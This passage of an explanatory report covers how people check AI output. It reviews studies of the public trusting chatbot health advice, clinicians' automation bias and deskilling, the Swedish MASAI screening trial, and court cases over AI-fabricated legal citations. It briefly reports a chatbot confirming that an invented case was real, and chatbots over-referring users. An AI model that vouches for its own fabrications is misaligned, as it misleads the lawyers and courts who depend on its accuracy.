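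In one experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time. In another, participants who did not know the source called the doctors' answers valid 81% of the time, the accurate AI answers 95% and the inaccurate ones 87%. They were about as willing to follow inaccurate AI advice (3.85 on a five-point scale) as accurate AI advice (4.00). They rated their tendency to seek medical attention at 3.66 after an inaccurate AI answer and 3.56 after an accurate one, a difference that could easily be chance. If people are as likely to see a doctor after good advice as after bad, they are not using their own judgement to identify the visits that matter most.

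That experiment may overstate how gullible people are. The "low accuracy" answers included ones that most of the physicians had rated only "maybe", so some may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. Participants were also imagining someone else's symptoms. They found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which could explain some of their preference for the AI.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found more scepticism. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about chest pain, rashes, headaches with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Five of the conversations contained advice they classed as inaccurate, and between 11% and 36% of participants thought each of these was accurate. The share was highest for the headache, where a mistake could be serious. No clinician had checked the classification, but the advice was probably easier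 to fault than GPT-3's borderline answers.

### Choosing the right level of care

A referral is useful only if it leads to the right kind of care, which the chatbot has to choose based on what the user writes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, conducted with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom in 2024. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. They then chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual methods, which were mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

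When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level about as often as these users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

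Much of the loss happened during the conversation. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or slightly more, but users often left it out of their final answer.

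Even if every participant had given the model the whole scenario and copied its recommendation, they would still have chosen the wrong level of care in about 44% of cases. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would. Participants also had no real pain or fear. Either could make a patient describe their symptoms more fully, or panic and leave things out.

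### Does the message itself make a difference?

The experiments on messages have measured what people say they would do, with mixed results. In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of who had written them. An AI label gives readers much of the same information as a medical disclaimer. The AI label generally had little effect on participants' ratings, although they trusted accurate AI answers more when the label attributed them to a doctor.

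Denecke and Gabarron asked participants whether they would seek a second opinion, and found that the effect of disclaimers varied between scenarios. Their study can't isolate the reason, because the conversations with and without disclaimers also differed in accuracy and tone, and some disclaimers only stated limits while others asked the user to consult a provider.

The most favourable result comes from a smaller study that tested a stronger message. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021), 32 people asked four simulated voice assistants about medicines and received advice that clinicians had judged harmful. For some questions, the assistant also told them not to act on the advice without first talking to a physician. People who heard this were significantly more likely to say they would contact a physician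 or other health professional before acting.

This suggests that a direct instruction works better than a statement of limits, at least at changing what people intend to do. But participants stated their intentions moments after hearing the instruction, and they did not have to act on them. A real patient has to find an appointment and perhaps pay for it, often after the symptoms have eased.

None of these studies recorded whether anyone went to a doctor. A company could find out by randomly showing consenting users no message, a medical disclaimer, or a referral with a time frame, and comparing how many in each group saw a professional. It would have to count urgent and minor complaints separately, because sending more people with colds to a doctor is not a success. With users' permission, OpenAI could count visits in the medical records that users have connected to ChatGPT instead of relying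 on users' memory.

### What companies promote and what they disclaim

KFF notes that several large technology companies have recently launched health products, promoting them as personalised tools that users can connect to their medical records. These products appeal to people who want answers about their own bodies, which a general medical website cannot give. In KFF's poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes.

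OpenAI's health notice rules out diagnosis and treatment, and its usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Someone who connects their medical records and asks what a raised liver reading means for them is asking for tailored advice. The policy makes the user responsible for involving a professional, but the product is most useful to people who don't have ready access to one.

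The promotion and the notice can be consistent. A chatbot can explain the terms in a blood test or help a patient prepare questions without replacing the doctor, and 46% of the health users in the Gallup survey said AI had made them more confident talking with a provider. The problem is using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor at all, as 16% of American adults did in the past year. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone they don't need a doctor, no doctor will be there to catch the mistake.

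Users may not share the companies' stated view of the product either. About 65% of the AI users KFF surveyed said a major or minor reason they used it was that they considered its information as reliable as a health care provider's.

### The case for fewer disclaimers

One argument for dropping disclaimers is that the models have improved, and when answers are usually right, a warning on every one is usually a false alarm. Sharma and colleagues found that models with higher diagnostic accuracy on images included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), though this does not show that companies removed them for that reason. They consider the trend dangerous because a fluent and mostly accurate model can lead people to believe its answers have a doctor's approval.

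Models can be less accurate at home than in tests. Those in the British experiment did far better when given a complete scenario than when given what people typed. Models can also repeat errors in what users give them. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a test in which nine language models accepted medical misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. One prompt contained a discharge note that wrongly advised patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk.

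Chatbots that refer nearly everyone to a doctor also risk causing warning fatigue. Bickmore and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people become annoyed by frequent spoken warnings and ignore them, especially if they are false alarms. If a chatbot tells both a patient with a minor rash and a patient with chest pain to see a doctor, the advice doesn't help either of them decide how quickly to go. Over-referral also fills appointments that sicker people need, although Bean and colleagues found no significant evidence that chatbot users rated their problems as more urgent than other people did.

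The most sympathetic argument against only telling people to see a doctor is that some can't afford a visit. A chatbot that says nothing else has not helped them, and one that explains which symptoms are dangerous may give them the best advice available. But these users also have the most to lose from a wrong answer, because no later appointment will correct it. They need a more specific referral, perhaps to a pharmacist, a nurse helpline or a low-cost clinic. In an emergency, they need to know that American hospitals with emergency departments must examine them even if they can't pay.

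These arguments are strong against the standard disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor, but much weaker against a referral that depends on the patient's condition. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the case. Reis considers a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard, but warns that cautious referrals could overload health services.

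Adapting the message to the chatbot's own mistakes would be harder. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, a test on ten fictional eye emergencies, found almost no relation for DeepSeek R1 between how often its answers carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so users could not have relied on the disclaimer to spot risky answers. The models in Reis's study could at least distinguish more urgent symptoms from less urgent ones, which a patient can act on without knowing whether the rest of the answer is right.

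## Do clinicians catch the errors of medical AI?

When a chatbot refers a user to a doctor, that doctor may also consult AI. Clinicians catch some of AI's errors, but they miss a large share of the wrong output that researchers plant in tests, and experience only partly protects them. The best results come from a Swedish screening trial that used AI to decide how much human attention each image received.

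### Where the clinician stands

Hospitals use AI in three main ways, and each gives the clinician a different job.

| Role of the AI | What happens | What the clinician can compare the output with |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The clinician examines an image and the AI adds marks or an opinion | Their own reading of the image |
| First sorter | The AI scores each case, and the score decides how many people look at it | The image, with the score already in view |
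| Drafter | The AI writes a note, a reply or a list of diagnoses for the clinician to edit | Memory of the visit, the chart or the patient |

An AI used as a second reader does the least harm when it misses something, provided the clinician has actually read the image first. If an AI that sorts images misses a tumour, that image gets less human attention than it should. When an AI writes a draft, its omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to question.

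### Planted errors in medical images

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a suggested category. The radiologists believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

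| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got most of the images wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. When it was right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost identically, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists would resist a bad suggestion.

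The experiment probably doesn't predict accuracy in a clinic. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient depended on the answers. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since choosing between neighbouring categories can be a close call. Rarer errors might be easier to catch because they would stand out, or harder because radiologists would trust the system more.

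Expertise protected readers better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks but only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. A false mark may be easier to reject than a wrong category because it gives the expert a specific spot to inspect.

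Telling clinicians that a system is unreliable does not seem to be enough to make them catch its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice despite such a warning.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI would notice when a language model's advice was wrong (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). In 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

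The researchers gave a random half of the physicians the model's recommendations unchanged and gave the other half the same recommendations with errors inserted into three of the six. Physicians who did not know which group they were marking scored the answers. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%; after statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

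The averages probably understate the harm from the AI's errors, because half of the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If the errors affected only the other half, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. The doctors also couldn't examine the patient or ask another question, which is often how doctors discover that a diagnosis doesn't fit.

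The FDA's exemption for decision support relies partly on explanations, but these may not protect clinicians from wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions, summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing them a visual explanation did not eliminate the effect.

A follow-up trial had more success by telling doctors which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the judgement of three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).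 The benefit could be smaller outside the trial, because other models may easily detect an error that a researcher has planted but would give a green light to a mistake they share.

### Drafted messages and notes

Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients have done worse still. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes. If 5% of drafts contained an error, review at that rate would leave about 3.3% to 3.8% of drafts wrong, even if the reviewers introduced no new mistakes.

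In real use, clinicians can also discard the draft. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors in 1,570 drafted replies. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. Clinicians were better at avoiding drafts with obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting.

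Some subtle clinical errors were more common in the drafts that clinicians used. For example, failure to direct a patient to more urgent care was 1.1 percentage points more common. One draft in 132 is about 0.8%, so one or two messages could account for this difference. Clinicians may also have corrected those errors before sending. The pattern is what one would expect if clinicians read the drafts in a hurry, but confirming it would require a larger sample.

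*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts. They edited nearly all of those they did use and did not consistently save time. This may be quite good supervision, but a clinician who rejects nine drafts in ten gets little benefit from the product.

An AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, relies even more heavily on review because the note becomes part of the patient's record. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from the same 142 consultations. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and 618 survived. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one verified failure, depending on how strict the standard was. Without an agreed way to count the errors in drafts, a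 hospital cannot work out what share its clinicians catch.

*From authoring to editing*, a proposal for training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that reviewing the notes protects patients only if clinicians do it and are competent at it. It argues that the published evidence addresses neither condition, because evaluations have concentrated on time and workload. In one pilot, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and completed a safety evaluation for 356 of them (4.7%). They may well have read the others before signing, but the evaluations don't show how carefully.

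### Is there time to check?

A drafting tool saves less time the more checking it needs. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, American physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients, so they have good reason to want an AI scribe. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which adopting one was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. For a doctor who sees 16 patients in that time, one extra minute of checking per note would cancel the saving. *Beyond Time Saved* also cites a study in which scribe users saw modestly more patients each week, which suggests that at least some of the saved time does not go into checking.

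Radiologists have even less time per case. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* cites earlier studies in which reading an ordinary screening mammogram took 25 to 59 seconds. That may be enough for a specialist who reads thousands a year and has the whole image to judge from. But a doctor checking a drafted reply about a drug may have to open the chart and look up the latest lab results, which can take longer than writing the reply.

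Clinicians who use AI scribes are unusually well placed to catch errors, because they were in the room and know what the patient said. But their memory fades over a day of appointments, and they may accept a plausible draft where they no longer remember the details. The note is easiest to check right after the visit, but the next patient is waiting then.

### Does routine use weaken unaided skill?

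Doctors who use AI routinely may lose the skill they need to catch its errors, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss of skill at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

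In late 2021, the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, then switched it on or off depending on the date. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

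The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres could then take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the searching. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce.

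The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so something may have reduced detection in all the later examinations. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill that affected doctors with and without AI would explain this. The researchers suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit because using it had already made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided colonoscopy.

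*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' separate colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring about the risk that doctors' skills decline with AI use. Firmer evidence would require randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it.

### A screening programme designed around the AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) provides the strongest evidence in favour of combining clinicians with AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the new procedure worked:

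1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists had to read the image without the marks before turning them on.
4. They had instructions to call back women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

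A radiologist always made the final decision. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

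| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. Waiting for the interval cancers also let the researchers count both the cases that people caught and those they missed, a count that crash reports and court records lack.

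The procedure worked partly because it changed what the radiologists looked at. In the first 40,000 women screened with AI, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, but they contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. That is about one detected cancer in every 14 examinations, compared with about one in 5,000 among examinations scored 1 to 7. The second reader spent time on images where cancer was relatively common, and the vigilance experiments suggest this makes cancer easier to detect.

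Lång and colleagues deliberately used AI's influence on people. They expected radiologists who knew an image was high-risk to miss fewer cancers, and those who knew it was low-risk to raise fewer false alarms. The radiologists still used their own judgement, calling back only 189 of the 490 women in the riskiest 1%. Of those 189 women, 136 had cancer.

An instruction to "review the AI's output" leaves the user to decide which cases deserve a second look, whether to form an opinion before seeing the output, and when to overrule the software. The MASAI researchers decided most of this in advance and then measured whether it worked.

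MASAI can't show which part of the procedure produced the benefit, or how often radiologists caught the AI's errors. All the images were read at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The AI group also had more in situ cancers (68, compared with 45), which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Some of these would never have harmed the patient, though the lowest-grade kind did not increase. The low-risk images may become a weak point, because a single radiologist reads thousands of them without finding a cancer and knows that the software rated them low-risk. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow with time.

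Results from routine screening elsewhere are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women either way. Such studies don't assign women at random, so they are weaker evidence than MASAI. Detection software does not always help. According to Lång and colleagues, an older generation of it increased false positives so much that its use could not be justified.

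### Would the AI do better without the clinician?

Clinicians who catch as few errors as those in the study of drafted messages can easily make an accurate system's results worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the clinician corrects 30% of those errors. That corrects 1.5% of all cases, but the clinician would cancel the benefit by wrongly changing about 1.6% of the AI's correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, wrongly changing about 0.6% of its correct answers would cancel the benefit.

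Clinicians sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs from one AI model and distrusted 37 correct ones.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI prediction they were shown was wrong in only 120 cases (2.3%), but they gave the correct diagnosis in just 91.3%, so in at least 340 cases they were wrong even though the AI was right. The AI still helped them, since 477 of their diagnoses changed from wrong to right. They would have scored higher by copying every prediction, but nobody could have known that without first checking the AI against the correct diagnoses, and the AI might do worse at another hospital.

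Trials of language models show a similar but weaker pattern. *AI Consilium* describes two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and did not reliably beat the model alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who received the AI's opinion first with doctors who received it second. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

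Breast screening gives a different result when radiologists and software judge separately. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Both differences could be due to chance, but the order suggests that the radiologist added something. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists in that trial could not see the AI's results while reading. Their errors were therefore more likely to differ from the AI's than if they had seen its results first.

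Tests of AI alone can also overstate how well the software performs, because in a written case somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. People in the British chatbot experiment often failed to do this. A doctor who adds little by reviewing the final diagnosis may still be essential for finding out what is wrong.

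## Do lawyers check what AI writes for them?

Many lawyers don't, though nobody knows what share. Courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about AI-invented material in filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves. Most of this material consists of fabricated citations, meaning references to court decisions or quotations that do not exist. Unlike a clinician weighing a suggested diagnosis, a lawyer can quickly look up whether a case is real, so fabricated citations usually reach a court because nobody checked them.

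### A duty older than the software

Lawyers had to verify their sources long before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal civil case, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe its arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A court can punish a violation, but only as severely as it needs to deter the offender and others. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how an Arizona judge applied the rule in *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*. Lawyers have to read the cases they cite, rely on legitimate authority, and review their subordinates' work before filing it.

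The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the profession's existing ethical rules to generative AI. The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the limits of the tools they use. The duty of candour forbids false statements of law to a court and requires lawyers to correct any they have made. Senior lawyers must also supervise how others in the firm use AI. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, quotes the opinion's instruction that managers "must establish clear policies" on permitted uses. How much checking the opinion requires depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own version of the rules.

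The leading ruling in England is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited were invented. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, even if someone else did the research. The barrister Matthew Lee, in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, notes that the court also called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession.

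These duties apply whatever the vendor's terms say. The LexisNexis clause that makes users responsible for verification repeats a duty lawyers already owe the court, and it mainly affects the relationship between the lawyer and LexisNexis.

### From one case to more than two thousand

The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the brief without checking the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find several of them. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his reason that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Castel also found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously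 avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court.

Damien Charlotin started a database of legal cases involving AI-invented material in April 2025 to find out whether it was a real problem. He generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on invented material. He excludes mere allegations, though he uses his judgement to make some exceptions. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 in late November.

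About two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to search. Vaquill counted 1,492 cases from the United States among the 2,184 in the data it downloaded on 12 October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587, or 39%. The number involving lawyers has risen quickly.

| Year | American cases involving a lawyer |
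|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Many of these lawyers received only a warning or an order to explain themselves. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases and a financial penalty or fee award in 158.

Counts in other countries have also risen. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October. When the count was 38, people representing themselves accounted for 21 and lawyers for 10. National Magazine (2026), a Canadian legal publication, reports seven Canadian decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 51 in 2026 by mid-April. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in only 74% of them.

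None of these counts gives a rate, because they don't include the total number of filings that used AI. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered." He may be right, since American federal courts alone receive hundreds of thousands of civil cases a year, but the database isn't enough to confirm it.

The counts also grow when people look harder for errors. Opposing lawyers now have a financial reason to look, because several courts have awarded them fees for finding errors. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, the award was just over $8,000. Lawyers who miss an opponent's fabrications may face criticism themselves. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeals court said that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause." Software also helps find fabrications. In one Kansas case, the court warned a litigant without establishing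 whether his brief contained any, and Charlotin found at least two with PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed.

Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a better estimate. Oliver Roberts has a more modest proposal, which is to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the federal courts' administrative office (*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?*, in the legal technology newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026). This would make the count of sanctions more complete, but it would still leave out errors that nobody found.

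### How Sullivan & Cromwell's checks failed

Large firms have more people to check a brief than a lawyer working alone, but checks still failed at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious firms. It was acting in the American bankruptcy proceedings of Prince Global Holdings, a company linked to forced-labour scams in Cambodia. Liquidators were trying to trace billions of dollars in cryptocurrency to repay victims.

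Sullivan & Cromwell had an AI policy and a general review of legal citations, which applied whether or not anyone had used AI. Under the AI policy, lawyers had to complete two training modules, and the firm tracked who had done so, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026). The firm's office manual also included the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything."

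Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026, according to *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). Whoever prepared it did not follow the firm's AI policy. The citation review then missed what the AI had made up, along with other errors that seemed at least partly human. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the problems and told Sullivan & Cromwell.

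Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, learned of the errors on a Thursday and wrote to the judge that Saturday, 18 April. With his letter he sent roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents, whose errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cases. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm rechecked everything it had filed in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) says the firm was considering changes to its training and review.

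More training would address only part of this failure, because a record of who finished a course doesn't show who checked a particular citation. The failure of the citation review is more worrying, since the review should have worked even if every lawyer had ignored the AI policy. A stricter process could require a named person to find each quotation in its source and record having done so, and could block filing until every check was recorded. That would enforce the firm's instruction, although a hurried reviewer could still record the checks without reading the sources.

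The opponent had independent access to the cases and a strong reason to find mistakes, and its check caught the error. But the check came after filing, and according to Above the Law, the error delayed the liquidators by a couple of weeks.

### A correction that led to suspension

The lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* fared much worse before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in June 2026. After errors came to light in their filing, they submitted a motion to correct it that neither admitted they had used AI nor apologised. The court fined them $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the motion had done both.

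The court therefore punished the lawyers for not verifying what they filed and for then correcting the text without explaining how the errors got there. The judges told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and their opponents immediately and disclose its source, as Sullivan & Cromwell had done in a letter two months earlier.

Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had reasoned similarly in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February. It imposed a $2,500 penalty and said that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a smaller one. Such leniency encourages lawyers to admit their mistakes, which saves the court time, but it does less to encourage them to check their work before filing.

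### Why lawyers don't check

Most explanations of why checks fail come from lawyers trying to avoid punishment, and some are false. A Colorado lawyer knew before the hearing that his citations were wrong, but he blamed an intern for them. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a New York judge said a lawyer "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true." Still, several explanations recur, and some fit what the courts found.

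Time pressure is one reason lawyers don't check what AI writes. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) says it shows up in Charlotin's data, and Sullivan & Cromwell's error occurred in an emergency motion. But deadlines are also why lawyers want AI. If a tool can draft a brief in an hour, a lawyer can start later and leave no time to check it.

Delegation causes trouble because each person can assume someone else has checked the work. In *Montes*, the lawyers said a law clerk had filed an earlier version of the brief by mistake. The judge called this a "blame game" because the lawyers never addressed their own duty to review the brief. In *Mata*, the lawyer who signed the filing had trusted a colleague, and in the second *Ayinde* case, the solicitor had trusted the client.

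Lawyers have also used AI to check AI. The lawyer in *Mata* had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it supplied was real, and it said yes. In a Louisiana case three years later, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a motion. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. This case is particularly discouraging because the clerk's check had worked, but the lawyer left the next one to Claude. Masnick (2026) reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group also filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

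Some lawyers who cite AI output may not have meant to use AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. A policy on approved AI tools might not have prevented this, but looking up the case would have.

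### Are specialist tools safer?

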